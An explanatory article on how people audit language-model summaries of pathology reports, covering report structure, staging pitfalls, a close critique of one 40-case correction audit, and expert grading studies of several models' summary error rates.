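# Human audit of language-model summaries of pathology reports

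## Pathology reports, their summaries and what a reviewer compares

A pathology report records what a pathologist, a doctor who identifies disease by studying cells and tissue, found in a sample from a patient. These reports can be long and technical, and researchers have begun to summarize them with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a human audit, a person compares some of the summaries with the original reports (the source reports) and records the errors. Auditors look for unsupported additions, which have no basis in the source report and which many papers call hallucinations. They also look for misstatements, which conflict with the source report (such as the wrong breast or the wrong stage), and omissions, which leave out relevant information.

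### What a pathology report contains

The tissue comes from a biopsy, which removes a sample, or from an operation that removes some or all of a tumour. According to *Pathology Reports*, a fact sheet for patients from the US National Cancer Institute, the report provides the definitive diagnosis of a cancer. Doctors also use the report to describe how far the cancer extends (staging) and to plan treatment. It often appears in the patient's online portal when the doctor receives it, so some patients read it before anyone has explained it.

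The clinical history, usually near the start of the report, gives the patient's medical background and the reason for the procedure, as supplied by the doctor who took or ordered the sample. The gross description records what the pathologist can see and measure without a microscope, such as the specimen's colour, weight and size. The microscopic description covers the cells, including how abnormal they look and whether they have invaded nearby tissue. The final diagnosis often appears at the top of the page, and the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Pathology Report* calls it the most important part. A comment may follow, in which the pathologist explains a doubt, recommends further tests or notes that some results are pending.

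Many cancer reports also have a synoptic section, a checklist of the main findings. The College of American Pathologists' *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018) requires each entry to pair a data element with its answer, as in "Tumor size: 5.5 cm". One of the College's sample reports, on a kidney cancer, contains every required finding but fails this requirement because the findings are in running prose.

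Some results come from further tests on the tissue. Immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to show whether tumour cells carry particular proteins, and molecular tests look for changes in their genes. A breast cancer report, for example, gives results for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors and the protein HER2, which help doctors choose a treatment. These tests can take days longer than the rest of the work, so the pathologist may issue the report and add the results later in an addendum. SEER's *Pathological Examinations*, a training module for people who code cases for American cancer registries, notes that an addendum can change the original diagnosis. A summary that matches the diagnosis at the top of the page can therefore be out of date.

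Other features of pathology reports can also lead a reviewer to make mistakes. One case can include several pieces of tissue from the same operation, and the pathologist describes each separately, as SNOMED International's *General Cancer Report Structure* sets out. Style and layout vary with the pathologist, the hospital and habits learned in training, which *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data* describes as an obstacle to automated extraction. The gross and microscopic descriptions of a tumour can also conflict. SEER tells registrars to use the microscopic description when this happens, so a tumour size copied accurately from the gross description may still be wrong.

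### Stage, margins and grade

Most cancer reports give the stage in TNM notation. T describes the main tumour, N the nearby lymph nodes and M any spread to distant parts of the body (metastasis). A lowercase "p" prefix means that the category is based on pathology. In one of the College's sample reports, a colon cancer that has grown into the surrounding fat and reached one of 24 lymph nodes is staged pT3 pN1a.

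The distinction between pN0 and pNX causes a lot of trouble. pN0 means that the pathologist examined lymph nodes and found no cancer in them. *Blank Vs. X Definitions and Data Interpretation for AJCC Staging* (Gress, 2023) gives the definition of pNX used by the American Joint Committee on Cancer, which sets the staging rules: nobody examined a regional node under the microscope at any time from diagnosis through surgery. The College of American Pathologists has samples of both. A thyroid cancer with three nodes without cancer is pN0a, and a prostate cancer for which the surgeon submitted no nodes is pNX. Anyone who reads pNX as pN0 mistakes missing information for a finding that the nodes had no cancer.

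The rule has exceptions, and it has changed. On the College's 2018 form for gastrointestinal stromal tumours, pN0 covers both clear nodes and nodes of unknown status. In one throat cancer, under a 2026 staging manual, five clear nodes are too few for pN0, so the category is pNX, according to Omega Healthcare's *Tumor Tips* (2026), a bulletin from a registry-services firm. Since June 2021, the College's templates for surgical specimens have not offered pathologists pNX. Baker, Washington and colleagues (2021) explained that a tumour with an X cannot be staged, and that a pathologist often lacks the scans and surgical notes needed to decide whether an X is warranted. The doctor managing the patient can still assign pNX. A reviewer who sees pNX in a summary has to know which cancer the report is about and roughly when the pathologist wrote it.

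A margin is the edge of the tissue that the surgeon removed. It is negative if the pathologist finds no cancer cells there and positive if there are some, which suggests that part of the cancer is still in the patient. Grade measures how abnormal the cells look and is separate from stage. "Not otherwise specified" (NOS) after a tumour's name means that the pathologist gave the general type but no narrower subtype.

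### How a readable summary can be wrong

A language model generates a summary one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the instructions, the source report and the text so far. This basic process doesn't check the finished sentences against the report, so a summary can contain wording that is likely but false. These errors are hard to detect from the prose alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes such output as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's.

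In *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025) summarized cancer pathology reports with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The age of a patient in their forties had been removed from one report, leaving the fragment "-year-old patient", which the model changed to a one-year-old in its summary.

Other additions are reasonable guesses. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of phone calls about heart attack patients, one summary included a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver failure can cause. The callers had mentioned confusion and cirrhosis but not that diagnosis. The raters counted it as a hallucination, even though a doctor might well have drawn the same conclusion.

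### The use decides what counts as an error

Clinicians want summaries because the full record has become hard to get through. Patients now live longer and have repeated biopsies and genetic tests, and the reports for one person can run to dozens of pages, according to Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports*, an article on a study of 94 lung cancer patients. A summary for an oncologist choosing a drug can leave out the colour of the specimen, but leaving out a mutation is a serious error.

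Patients need a different kind of summary. In *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic's Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports*, Steimetz and colleagues (2025) gave reports to Claude 3 Opus, a model from February 2024, and asked for concise explanations suited to someone with no high-school education. In some of its errors, the model misread jargon. It explained "microsatellite stable", a result from a test for faulty DNA repair, as meaning that the tumour was progressing slowly, and it reported pNX as pN0.

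A good explanation for a patient has to contain things that are absent from the source report, such as what a lymph node is. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) measured how common such additions are in a related kind of text, plain-language summaries that scientists had written of their own medical research. Of 2,740 sentences, 44% added explanation, and about two thirds of those had no passage in the research abstract to check them against. A reviewer of patient summaries therefore can't treat everything absent from the source as an error, and has to judge from medical knowledge whether the added material is true.

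Added advice is more worrying than an added definition, because a patient might act on a recommendation that no doctor made. In radiology, *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) found that most unsupported additions were recommendations for follow-up, statements of confidence or supporting reasoning, and few were invented findings. An audit of patient summaries therefore needs a rule about advice before reviewers start reading.

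Some summaries are used as input to a research model rather than read by a person. Song and colleagues converted their summaries into lists of numbers and used those to predict survival. They had instructed the summarizing model to leave out the gross description, so they counted its inclusion as an error even where the details were correct and might have been useful to a surgeon.

Their reports were scanned documents, and the scanning software sometimes misread the zero in N0 as the letter O. A summary that repeats this mistake contains a copied error, meaning one already present in the input text. The summary passes if the reviewer treats the software's text as the source, but fails if the reviewer compares it with the original page.

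### Reading in both directions

A reviewer can compare a summary with its source report in two ways, and they find different errors. The reviewer can start from the summary and look for support in the report for each statement, which finds unsupported additions and misstatements. The reviewer can also start from the report, decide which findings matter and look for each of them in the summary, which finds omissions.

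Take an invented report of four sentences:

> Right breast, lumpectomy: invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, 1.8 cm. Carcinoma is present at the posterior margin. Three sentinel lymph nodes contain no carcinoma (pN0). The tumour is oestrogen receptor positive and HER2 negative.

And a summary of it:

> Grade 2 invasive ductal carcinoma of the right breast, 1.8 cm, oestrogen receptor positive and HER2 negative. Three sentinel lymph nodes are clear (pN0).

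A reviewer who checks only what the summary states will find the type, grade, side, size, receptors and nodes in the report and record no errors. But the summary omits the positive margin. Some of the cancer may still be in the breast, and a surgeon with only the summary would not know to consider another operation. A reviewer who starts from the report and checks the summary for each finding will notice the omission at the report's second sentence. A worse summary that added "margins clear" would have been easier to catch, because the first reviewer would have looked for the margin in the report and found the contradiction.

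In the extreme case, a summary consists entirely of sentences copied from the source. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) describes such a system, tested on biomedical and clinical text. Its summaries necessarily scored perfectly on an automated measure of source support because every sentence was copied, but according to the study, this does not make them clinically complete.

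Checking the source for omissions takes longer than checking the summary for unsupported statements. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors do both checks on 450 AI-written notes of primary care consultations. The doctors checked 12,999 sentences in the notes for support and 49,590 sentences in the transcripts for omissions, nearly four times as many. Pathology reports are more concise than conversation, so the ratio for them is probably smaller.

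Looking for omissions takes more judgement than checking for unsupported additions. A reviewer can check additions claim by claim, but has no fixed set of claims to work through when looking for omissions, as Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out about hospital records in *OmitEHR*. The reviewer has to decide what belonged in the summary. The effort seems worthwhile, because omissions may be the more common failure. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations.

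Unlike general hospital notes, a cancer pathology report has a synoptic section that lists the findings that matter for that cancer. A reviewer can check the summary against this list line by line. This check can miss pending tests, which may appear only in the comment, and late results, which may appear only in an addendum.

### Correcting, auditing and grading

People use "human-reviewed" for three different activities. One is full review, in which a person corrects every summary before anyone relies on it. The Northwestern University team envisions something similar. After further testing, physicians would upload pathology reports to an app and review the summaries it returns. Full review can protect each patient if the reviewer notices the errors, but it produces an error rate only if someone records the corrections.

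A sampled audit reviews a few summaries to judge the rest. Song and colleagues had 7,982 cases and reviewed the summaries of 40, chosen at random. No reviewer corrected the other 7,942, so any conclusions about them must be inferred statistically from the 40. The reviewer changed only false statements and did not add missing information, so the number of corrections does not measure omissions.

Grading a model in a study differs from full review, even when people screen every output. Steimetz and colleagues measured how often Claude 3 Opus made errors when explaining 1,134 pathology reports. Two trainee pathologists screened all the explanations, and two senior pathologists then ruled on the ones the trainees had flagged. The result applies only to that model, prompt and collection of reports.

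Such grades may not apply at another hospital. All 94 patients in the Northwestern study had seen the same thoracic radiation oncologist, according to *Application of Large Language Models for Condensation of Oncopathological Reports*, an earlier abstract of the work by Liu, John and colleagues. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested their models on data from an outside institution or population and only one analysed the risk to patients.

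## An audit by correction of 40 cancer report summaries

Song and colleagues audited their summaries to find out whether the language model's false statements had distorted their predictions of how long cancer patients would live. They first posted the work in May 2025 as *Multimodal Survival Modeling in the Age of Foundation Models* and published a revised version in 2026 with a new title and a fuller account of the errors. A reviewer compared 40 summaries with their source reports and corrected 24 of them. When the researchers ran the corrected summaries through their survival model, it separated high-risk from low-risk patients just as before.

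### From scanned page to summary

The reports came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection that links pathology reports to genetic data, slide images and survival times for more than 11,000 patients. The collection holds the reports as scanned PDFs, which Kefeli and Tatonetti (2024, *TCGA-Reports*) converted to text with Amazon's text-recognition software. Song and colleagues used that text for 7,982 patients across 32 types of cancer.

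The conversion software dropped the black bars that hid identifying details, so some sentences the language model received had gaps. Kefeli and Tatonetti did not correct spelling mistakes, whether from the pathologist or the scan. They excluded patients with more than one report, so the model never had to reconcile two reports on the same person. They also removed multiple-choice forms, because the software printed every option without showing which box the pathologist had ticked. The collection therefore has few of the checklist-style reports that are easiest to compare with a summary.

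*SCRIPT*, a study that predicted risk from 1,418 reports on bowel, stomach and liver cancers in the same collection, kept only reports that had converted to text without scanning errors. This avoids copied errors, but a hospital with old scanned records can't choose its reports this way.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same prompt for every report. In it, they described the model as a helpful assistant for digital pathology and told it to "extract and repeat the results" in a single paragraph, focusing on test results, diagnoses and clinical history. They also told it to include the microscopic findings, omit the gross description and add no comments of its own. They set the model to always choose the most likely next word, which makes its output nearly repeatable.

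The prompt doesn't mention margins, lymph nodes or stage by name. It excludes the gross description, so a model that followed it exactly could omit the tumour's size unless the report repeated it elsewhere. Song and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier survival study, in which an oncologist wrote a separate prompt for each cancer type. Their single prompt works for any cancer, but it can't list the findings that matter most in each one.

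### Forty cases and one reviewer

The researchers had divided the 7,982 cases into five sets of about 1,600, balanced for age, sex, race, ethnicity, cancer type and deaths. They trained each survival model on four sets and tested it on the fifth. All 40 audited cases came from the same test set, so the model that scored them had not been trained on them.

The researchers drew the 40 reports at random from that set, except that they kept the share of patients who had died at 27.5%, the same as in the whole collection, so about 11 of the 40 had died. The researchers don't mention balancing the sample by cancer type. The collection has 32 types, so 40 reports average little more than one per type. A sample of this size would include about five breast cancers on average and most likely no bile duct cancer, which accounts for only 33 of the 7,982 cases. It could easily miss an error that arises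 from the vocabulary of one uncommon cancer.

A medical student who had completed two years of preclinical study, the stage before training on hospital wards, made all the corrections. The student used a browser tool built for the task, which highlights matching passages in the report and the summary. The study of Claude 3 Opus described earlier relied on pathologists instead. A student can see that a summary has changed the number of nodes, but judging whether an X in a stage means the same thing in a thyroid cancer as in a stomach tumour takes more experience.

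No second reader reviewed the 40 summaries, so the number of errors the student missed is unknown. When the researchers sorted the student's corrections into categories, they found one that should not have been made. This step could not reveal errors the student had overlooked, because it covered only the corrections the student had made.

### Rules that leave omissions uncounted

The student followed three rules:

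- Change a statement only if the source report shows it to be false.
- Add no information that the summary did not already contain.
- Delete a false statement if the source report does not give the correct information.

The student applied the last rule to the summary for the one-year-old patient described earlier. The researchers had found the patient's approximate age in the collection's records, but it wasn't in the report, so the student deleted the mention of age to make the summary agree with the report.

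This was the right decision for the experiment, because the researchers wanted to know how false statements affected the predictions. If the student had added a true age or a missing tumour size, the corrected summary would have had more information as well as fewer falsehoods, and either could have caused a change in the predictions.

The same rules make the audit a poor guide to whether the summaries were complete, because a model can lower its error count by writing less. The invented breast cancer summary in the previous section would have passed without a correction despite the missing margin, and so would a summary consisting only of the words "Invasive ductal carcinoma of the right breast".

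In the 16 summaries that needed no correction, the student noticed none of the errors they were looking for. These summaries may still have left out a positive margin or a mutation.

### The 36 corrections

The 24 corrected summaries needed 36 corrections in total. Song and colleagues sorted the corrections into ten categories, which the table groups by kind of error.

| Correction | Number | Kind of error | Example or explanation |
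|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up information | 6 | Factual | Locations of tumour and benign tissue swapped |
| Lymph nodes | 5 | Factual | Wrong number of nodes without cancer |
| Copied scanning error | 5 | Typographical | N0 written with the letter O |
| Invented information | 4 | Factual | A reason for the biopsy that the report did not give |
| Gross description included | 4 | Instruction-breaking | Details that the prompt had told the model to omit |
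| Misread medical phrase | 4 | Factual | "Not otherwise specified" misinterpreted |
| Staging | 3 | Factual | An X for missing information read as a grade |
| Patient age | 3 | Factual | An age given although the source had none |
| Grammar | 1 | Typographical | An ambiguous sentence |
| Reviewer's mistake | 1 | None | A correction that was not needed |

Of the 36 corrections, 25 were for factual errors, 6 for typographical errors and 4 for failures to follow instructions. The remaining one was the student's mistake.

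In 18 of the 25 factual errors, the model misstated something in the report by attaching it to the wrong tissue, changing a number or misreading a term. The other 7 were unsupported additions, namely the four pieces of invented information and the three ages. The researchers call the exercise a test of hallucinations, which suggests invention, but a reviewer who looked only for invented material would have missed most of what the student found. The researchers suspect that lymph nodes led to so many errors because reports describe them in long stretches of text. Long passages give a model more chances to pair a number with the wrong specimen.

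The count of 24 corrected summaries out of 40 (60%) covers every kind of correction, including summaries whose only fault was a letter O in place of a zero or an accurate detail from the gross description. The researchers don't say how many summaries contained a factual error made by the model, but the number must be between 14 and 24, or 35% to 60% of the sample. The ten typographical and instruction-breaking corrections could account for at most ten of the 24 summaries, and the student's mistake adds none because it was in a summary that also had a scanning error. Even the exact share would apply only to this small 2024 model with this prompt, and a sample of 40 leaves a wide margin of error.

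The count of copied errors is probably too low. The letter O in a cancer stage looks wrong to anyone who knows the notation, but a tumour size in which the scanning software had turned a 3 into an 8 would not. The review tool displays the converted text, so the 8 would have appeared in both the report and the summary.

### How minor were they?

In the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues described the corrections as minor. In the revised version, they called them "generally qualitatively minor" and added that some types are more severe than others. They explained that many of the corrections involved details that were small relative to the rest of the summary, such as the number of lymph nodes without cancer. This is a judgement about how much of the text changed, and nobody rated how much harm each error could have done if a doctor had relied on it.

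The label "minor" seems fair for some rows of the table. An ambiguous sentence or an unwanted description of the specimen is unlikely to mislead an oncologist, and most oncologists would read NO as N0. Describing a patient as one year old is a more serious error, but a doctor would probably notice it because that age is absurd for most adult cancers.

The lymph node corrections are harder to dismiss. If a summary lists 12 clear nodes when the report lists 14, the patient usually remains pN0 and the treatment probably stays the same. If it lists no nodes with cancer when there was one, the stage is wrong. The number of clear nodes can also matter, as in the throat cancer in the previous section. The tally would put all of these errors in the same row.

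The staging errors raise a similar problem. In the researchers' example, the report had an X as a placeholder for something missing or unreported, and the model presented it as the tumour's grade. The researchers checked and found that the cancer in question has no such grade. A specialist might spot that too, but a patient or a general practitioner might conclude that someone had graded the tumour, and would not know that information was missing. These errors matter because, as Kefeli and Tatonetti point out, stage and grade help to guide treatment and to estimate a patient's outlook.

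Mixed-up information was the largest category, and the one example given is a swap between the locations of the tumour and benign tissue. When a surgeon has taken samples from several places, that error could direct attention to the wrong one. Mix-ups, lymph node errors and staging errors together make up 14 of the 36 corrections. Some of these may well have been trivial, but the counts alone can't show whether they were, because they record what each error was about and not whether it would have changed what a doctor did.

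### Why the survival predictions did not change

To predict survival, the researchers first turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. BioMistral, a language model adapted to biomedical writing, produced 4,096 numbers per summary, and a standard statistical method reduced these to 256. A Cox model, the usual tool for this kind of survival analysis, then estimated each patient's risk of dying at time *t*, given survival until then:

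h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₅₆x₂₅₆)

h₀(t) is a baseline risk shared by all patients, the x's are the 256 numbers from one patient's summary, and the b's are weights the model learned from the training cases. The sum inside the brackets is the patient's risk score. The researchers put patients with scores above the median in a high-risk group and the others in a low-risk group, then plotted how long patients in each group survived.

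They made new embeddings from the corrected summaries and applied the same Cox model with the same weights. They found no change in how well the scores separated the two groups.

The paper is not quite consistent about how many patients this comparison covered. The results section describes comparing "the subset of corrected reports" with the uncorrected versions, which suggests 24 patients. The figure caption refers to the 40 randomly sampled cases, and the methods section also points to all 40. If all 40 were included, the texts for 16 patients were identical before and after correction, so their risk scores could not have changed. That would make any effect of the corrections harder to see.

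Several features of the test made a change unlikely even if some of the errors were serious. One is that the type of cancer alone predicts survival almost as well as the summaries do. The researchers measured predictions with the concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score died sooner. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across all 7,982 cases, predictions from the summaries scored 0.752. A model given only the type of cancer scored 0.737, and adding the summaries raised this to 0.761. A summary that gets the lymph nodes wrong will usually still name the right cancer, so the survival model still has much of the information it relies on.

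Embeddings may also be insensitive to the details that the student corrected. Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with a right and a wrong answer, in this case stakes of 20% and 5%. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to that of the right answer. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was only slightly higher, at 56%, for single-digit numbers, which include many lymph node counts. One of the models, which like BioMistral is built on the language model Mistral 7B, scored 60% on single-digit numbers and 51% on two-digit numbers.

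Negation causes similar trouble. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test of negation.

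None of these studies tested BioMistral on pathology summaries. They also measured how similar whole embeddings were, whereas a Cox model can give extra weight to particular numbers in an embedding and may detect differences that an overall comparison misses. Still, the studies suggest that the predictions may have stayed the same because the corrections barely changed the embeddings, not because the corrections were unimportant.

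The survival model was also trained on thousands of uncorrected summaries. If those contained lymph node errors at a similar rate, the errors would have weakened the link between nodes and survival in the training data, and the model would probably have learned to give nodes less weight. Correcting 24 summaries after training can't undo that. To find out whether errors weaken the predictions overall, someone would have to correct the training summaries too and refit the model.

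Finally, only about 11 deaths were divided between the two groups, so the survival curves are rough and a modest effect could easily go undetected. The researchers gave no averaged result for this experiment because all the cases came from one test set.

The result is still evidence against a large effect, in which a few false statements would have greatly changed the risk groups. The study also has stronger evidence, from all the cases, that the summaries were useful for prediction. Embeddings of the full reports scored about 0.69 on the concordance index, against 0.752 for the summaries. The summaries did better in each of the eight most common cancers, and in cancer of the womb lining the score rose from 0.575 to 0.723. The benefit of shorter, more focused text was greater than any harm the errors did to the predictions.

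### Harmless for a research model, harmful for a patient

A survival model can tolerate errors in summaries that could harm individual patients. The model works with averages, so a summary that makes one patient look healthier may be offset by another that makes someone look sicker. But each patient's doctor is reading only one summary, and an error in it could lead to the wrong treatment.

Suppose one of the 40 summaries had said that a patient's lymph nodes were clear when two contained cancer. An oncologist who relied on that summary might have decided against chemotherapy. Yet the patient's risk score might have fallen only slightly and stayed on the same side of the median, which would have left the groups and their survival curves unchanged. Even if the score had crossed the median, one patient among 40 would have made little difference to the curves, so unchanged curves are weak evidence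 that a particular patient's summary was accurate.

The predictions also depend only on the details in a summary that relate to how long a patient is likely to live. A surgeon needs to know which breast the tumour is in, but that may have no bearing on survival, so the prediction could be just as accurate if a summary changed left to right. The experiment is therefore not evidence about whether Song and colleagues' summaries would be safe to use in a clinic, and they don't claim that it is.

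The result may not carry over to other research either. If a team used the same summaries to count how many patients had cancer in their lymph nodes, every lymph node error would directly affect the count, so the five lymph node corrections would matter most to that team.

Song and colleagues likewise claim only that correcting the summaries made no difference in their own study. They stress that such experiments are important as researchers and other users rely more on model-written text. They have made public their code, the review tool and the 40 summaries with their corrections. A pathologist could use these to rate the harm that each of the 36 errors might have caused, and to look for the omissions that the student's rules left out.

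## Studies in which experts grade pathology summaries

Song and colleagues had a medical student correct false statements one at a time. Most other researchers who check pathology summaries ask doctors to grade each one as a whole, with a label such as "partially correct" or with a score. Their reported error rates range from under 1% to over 90%. Some of that range comes from differences between the models, but much of it depends on who did the grading and what they counted as an error.

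### Two trainees and a panel

The largest of these studies is *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic's Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports*, in which Claude 3 Opus explained 1,134 reports for patients. Two trainees independently flagged explanations, and two senior pathologists graded those that either trainee had flagged. They graded an explanation "partially correct" if it had minor errors unlikely to affect the patient's care, and "medically incorrect" if it had significant errors that could affect it.

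The panel found errors in 57 explanations (5.03%), including 10 (0.88%) with significant errors. In 17 of the 57, the model misread or oversimplified a medical term, such as "microsatellite stable". In another 14, it got the location in the body wrong. In the other 26, it misunderstood an ambiguous report, misinterpreted the diagnosis or got the stage wrong, for example by confusing pNX with pN0.

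None of the five categories covers omissions, so the 5% is mainly a rate of false statements. The model must have left a lot out, because the researchers had asked for concise explanations.

Screening made a study of this size practical because the senior pathologists had to read only the flagged explanations. They could overrule a false alarm but could not catch an error that both trainees had missed, so the true number of errors is probably higher than 57.

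How much higher depends on what share of the errors the trainees missed. If each noticed 80% of the errors and their misses were independent, together they would miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If each noticed 60%, they would miss 16%. Their misses probably overlapped more than chance would predict, because two trainees are likely to have similar gaps in their knowledge.

The overlap between the two trainees' lists would give a rough estimate of how many errors they both missed, but the researchers don't report it. Suppose each trainee had found 40 of the 57 errors, with 23 on both lists. The second trainee would then have found 23 of the first one's 40, or 57.5%. If the second trainee found that share of all errors, their 40 would be 57.5% of about 70, leaving about 13 undiscovered. If the trainees shared blind spots, even 70 would be too low. Alternatively, the senior pathologists could have read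 a random sample of the unflagged explanations.

An earlier study used the same two-stage method on models from 2023. Steimetz, Minkowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Interpretation of Pathology Reports*, tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 1,134 reports from a teaching hospital in Brooklyn. Both studies appear to use the same reports, since the average readability scores of their source reports are identical. The panel found errors in 141 of Bard's explanations (12.4%) and 29 of GPT-4's (2.6%). The most common error for both models was reading pNX as pN0.

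The later study describes Claude's accuracy as comparable to GPT-4's, but Claude produced 57 flawed explanations, about twice GPT-4's 29. The earlier panel had three reviewers and the later panel had two, so differences between the panels may account for part of the gap.

Some of the grades in the earlier study were lenient. Steimetz and colleagues gave a miscount of the lymph nodes with cancer as an example of a minor error. They also recorded hallucinations separately from medical accuracy. Bard told one patient that they had recovered well from the removal of a harmless fatty lump. This wasn't in the report, but the reviewers still marked the explanation as medically correct.

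In another case, a bladder tumour specimen contained no muscle, so the pathologist could not tell whether the cancer had grown into the muscle. GPT-4 told the patient that it probably hadn't. The model treated missing information as good news, which is the same kind of mistake as reading pNX as pN0. The reviewers graded the explanation partially correct, although urologists often repeat the operation when the first specimen contains no muscle.

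### One-sentence diagnoses

*Pathology Made Simple* (2025) was a harder test, in which ChatGPT-4o reduced each of 120 reports on complex cases to a one-sentence diagnosis for medical professionals. Two pathologists independently scored the results for essential information, irrelevant detail and readability, and noted any critical errors.

| Specialty (40 reports each) | Mean score for essential information | Free of critical errors | Equivalent number with a critical error |
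|---|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanomas | 8.09 | 62.5% | 15 |
| Breast cancer | 8.15 | 77.5% | 9 |
| Lymphoma | 9.55 | 95% | 2 |

Across the three specialties, about 22% of the one-sentence summaries had a critical error, compared with significant errors in 0.88% of Claude's explanations. The choice of complex cases probably accounts for part of the difference. The format also matters, since one sentence has little room for a second specimen or a qualification. The researchers noted that ChatGPT had trouble with reports covering several specimens, which are common in breast surgery, whereas a lymphoma report often contains a single diagnosis.

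The average scores barely reflect these failures. Breast summaries averaged 8.15 for essential information even though nearly a quarter had a critical error, and 119 of the 120 sentences scored 10 out of 10 for readability.

### Models against physicians

Liu, John, Sarkar and colleagues compared models with physicians in the Northwestern study of lung cancer patients, published in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in April 2026. For each of the 94 patients, they took the pathology summary a physician had already written in the consultation note. They had six open models (Llama 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1) summarize the same pathology reports. Evaluators rated the summaries for correctness, completeness and conciseness, using the source reports as the reference standard. Northwestern University says a panel of oncologists also assessed potential clinical risk, but neither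 its article nor the paper's abstract gives the results.

DeepSeek-R1, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 scored higher than the physicians for completeness, with the largest gaps in molecular and genetic findings. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in correctness. The ratings therefore support calling the models' summaries more comprehensive but not more accurate, although The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden* opens by saying that the models did better at producing "accurate and comprehensive" summaries.

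The published P value of 1.000 for correctness does not prove that the models and physicians tied. In their 2025 conference abstract, Liu and colleagues gave P values of 0.064 to 0.088 for three of the four models, not far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but did not say whether the models or the physicians had scored higher. They had adjusted for multiple comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each P value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1. If they adjusted for more comparisons in the final paper, there could be a real difference despite the P value of 1.000.

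All six models beat the physicians on the automated measures. Three of these, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, score a summary mainly by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A fourth, BERTScore, uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the two texts. Researchers often use a good human-written summary as the reference, but Liu and colleagues used the source report itself. A summary could therefore score well by repeating the report's wording, and a complete copy would have scored highest.

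If a report says that the tumour cells are positive for TTF-1 and negative for p40, a model that repeats the sentence gets credit for every word, but a physician who writes "lung adenocarcinoma", the diagnosis the results support, gets no credit for understanding them.

Human evaluators can recognize a paraphrase, but their completeness ratings may also have been unfair to the physicians. A radiation oncologist writes a consultation note to plan treatment and can reasonably leave out a negative mutation test or a stain that doesn't affect the plan. An evaluator who compares the note with the full report will still see an omission. The completeness score combines these reasonable omissions with others that may have been dangerous, such as a missing mutation for which a drug exists. To separate them, the evaluators would have had to decide whether each missing item could have changed the patient's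 care.

The physicians' summaries also came from a single radiation oncologist's clinic, and their writers were doing ordinary clinical work and had no reason to expect a grade. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same instructions. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) did this with 70 simulated primary care records, and raters found similar numbers of inaccuracies, 11 in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The raters weren't told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time, so any bias about AI could still have affected their scores.

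### How far graders agree

Liu and colleagues had several evaluators repeat the ratings for only one model, Llama 3.1. The results were consistent, but the ratings of the other five models may reflect one person's judgement, and experts in other studies have often disagreed with each other.

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues had seven open models explain 23 complex Japanese cases for a newly qualified doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians scored the explanations from 1 (does not work as an explanation) to 5 (usable without revision), without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give each explanation the same score and close to 0 when the scores depend little on which explanation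 is being rated. The highest value for any model was 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. Averaging the scores within each group raised these values only to 0.444 and 0.466.

Kawai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in both medical judgement and taste. Their scale combines the two, since an explanation could lose points for a medical error or for its structure.

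A grader's profession can also affect the result. For *Bridging the gap* (2025), Proctor, Nusbaum and colleagues wrote 35 prostate biopsy reports and had GPT-4 explain them. None of the five pathologists who graded the explanations saw a potential for severe harm in any of them, but at least one of the five urologists saw it in 20%. The pathologists were unanimously comfortable sharing 80% of the explanations with a patient or another clinician, while the urologists were unanimously comfortable sharing only 40%.

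Some studies report how often experts agree with a statement about a summary rather than how many errors they find, which makes the results hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, Khanmammadova, Gevorkyan and colleagues (2025) had nine urologists rate ChatGPT-3.5's explanations of 25 sample reports on prostate removals. In 15 of the 225 ratings, the urologist disagreed that the explanation described the surgical margins accurately. Perhaps two explanations were wrong and nearly every urologist noticed, or, much more worryingly, 15 were wrong and only one urologist noticed each.

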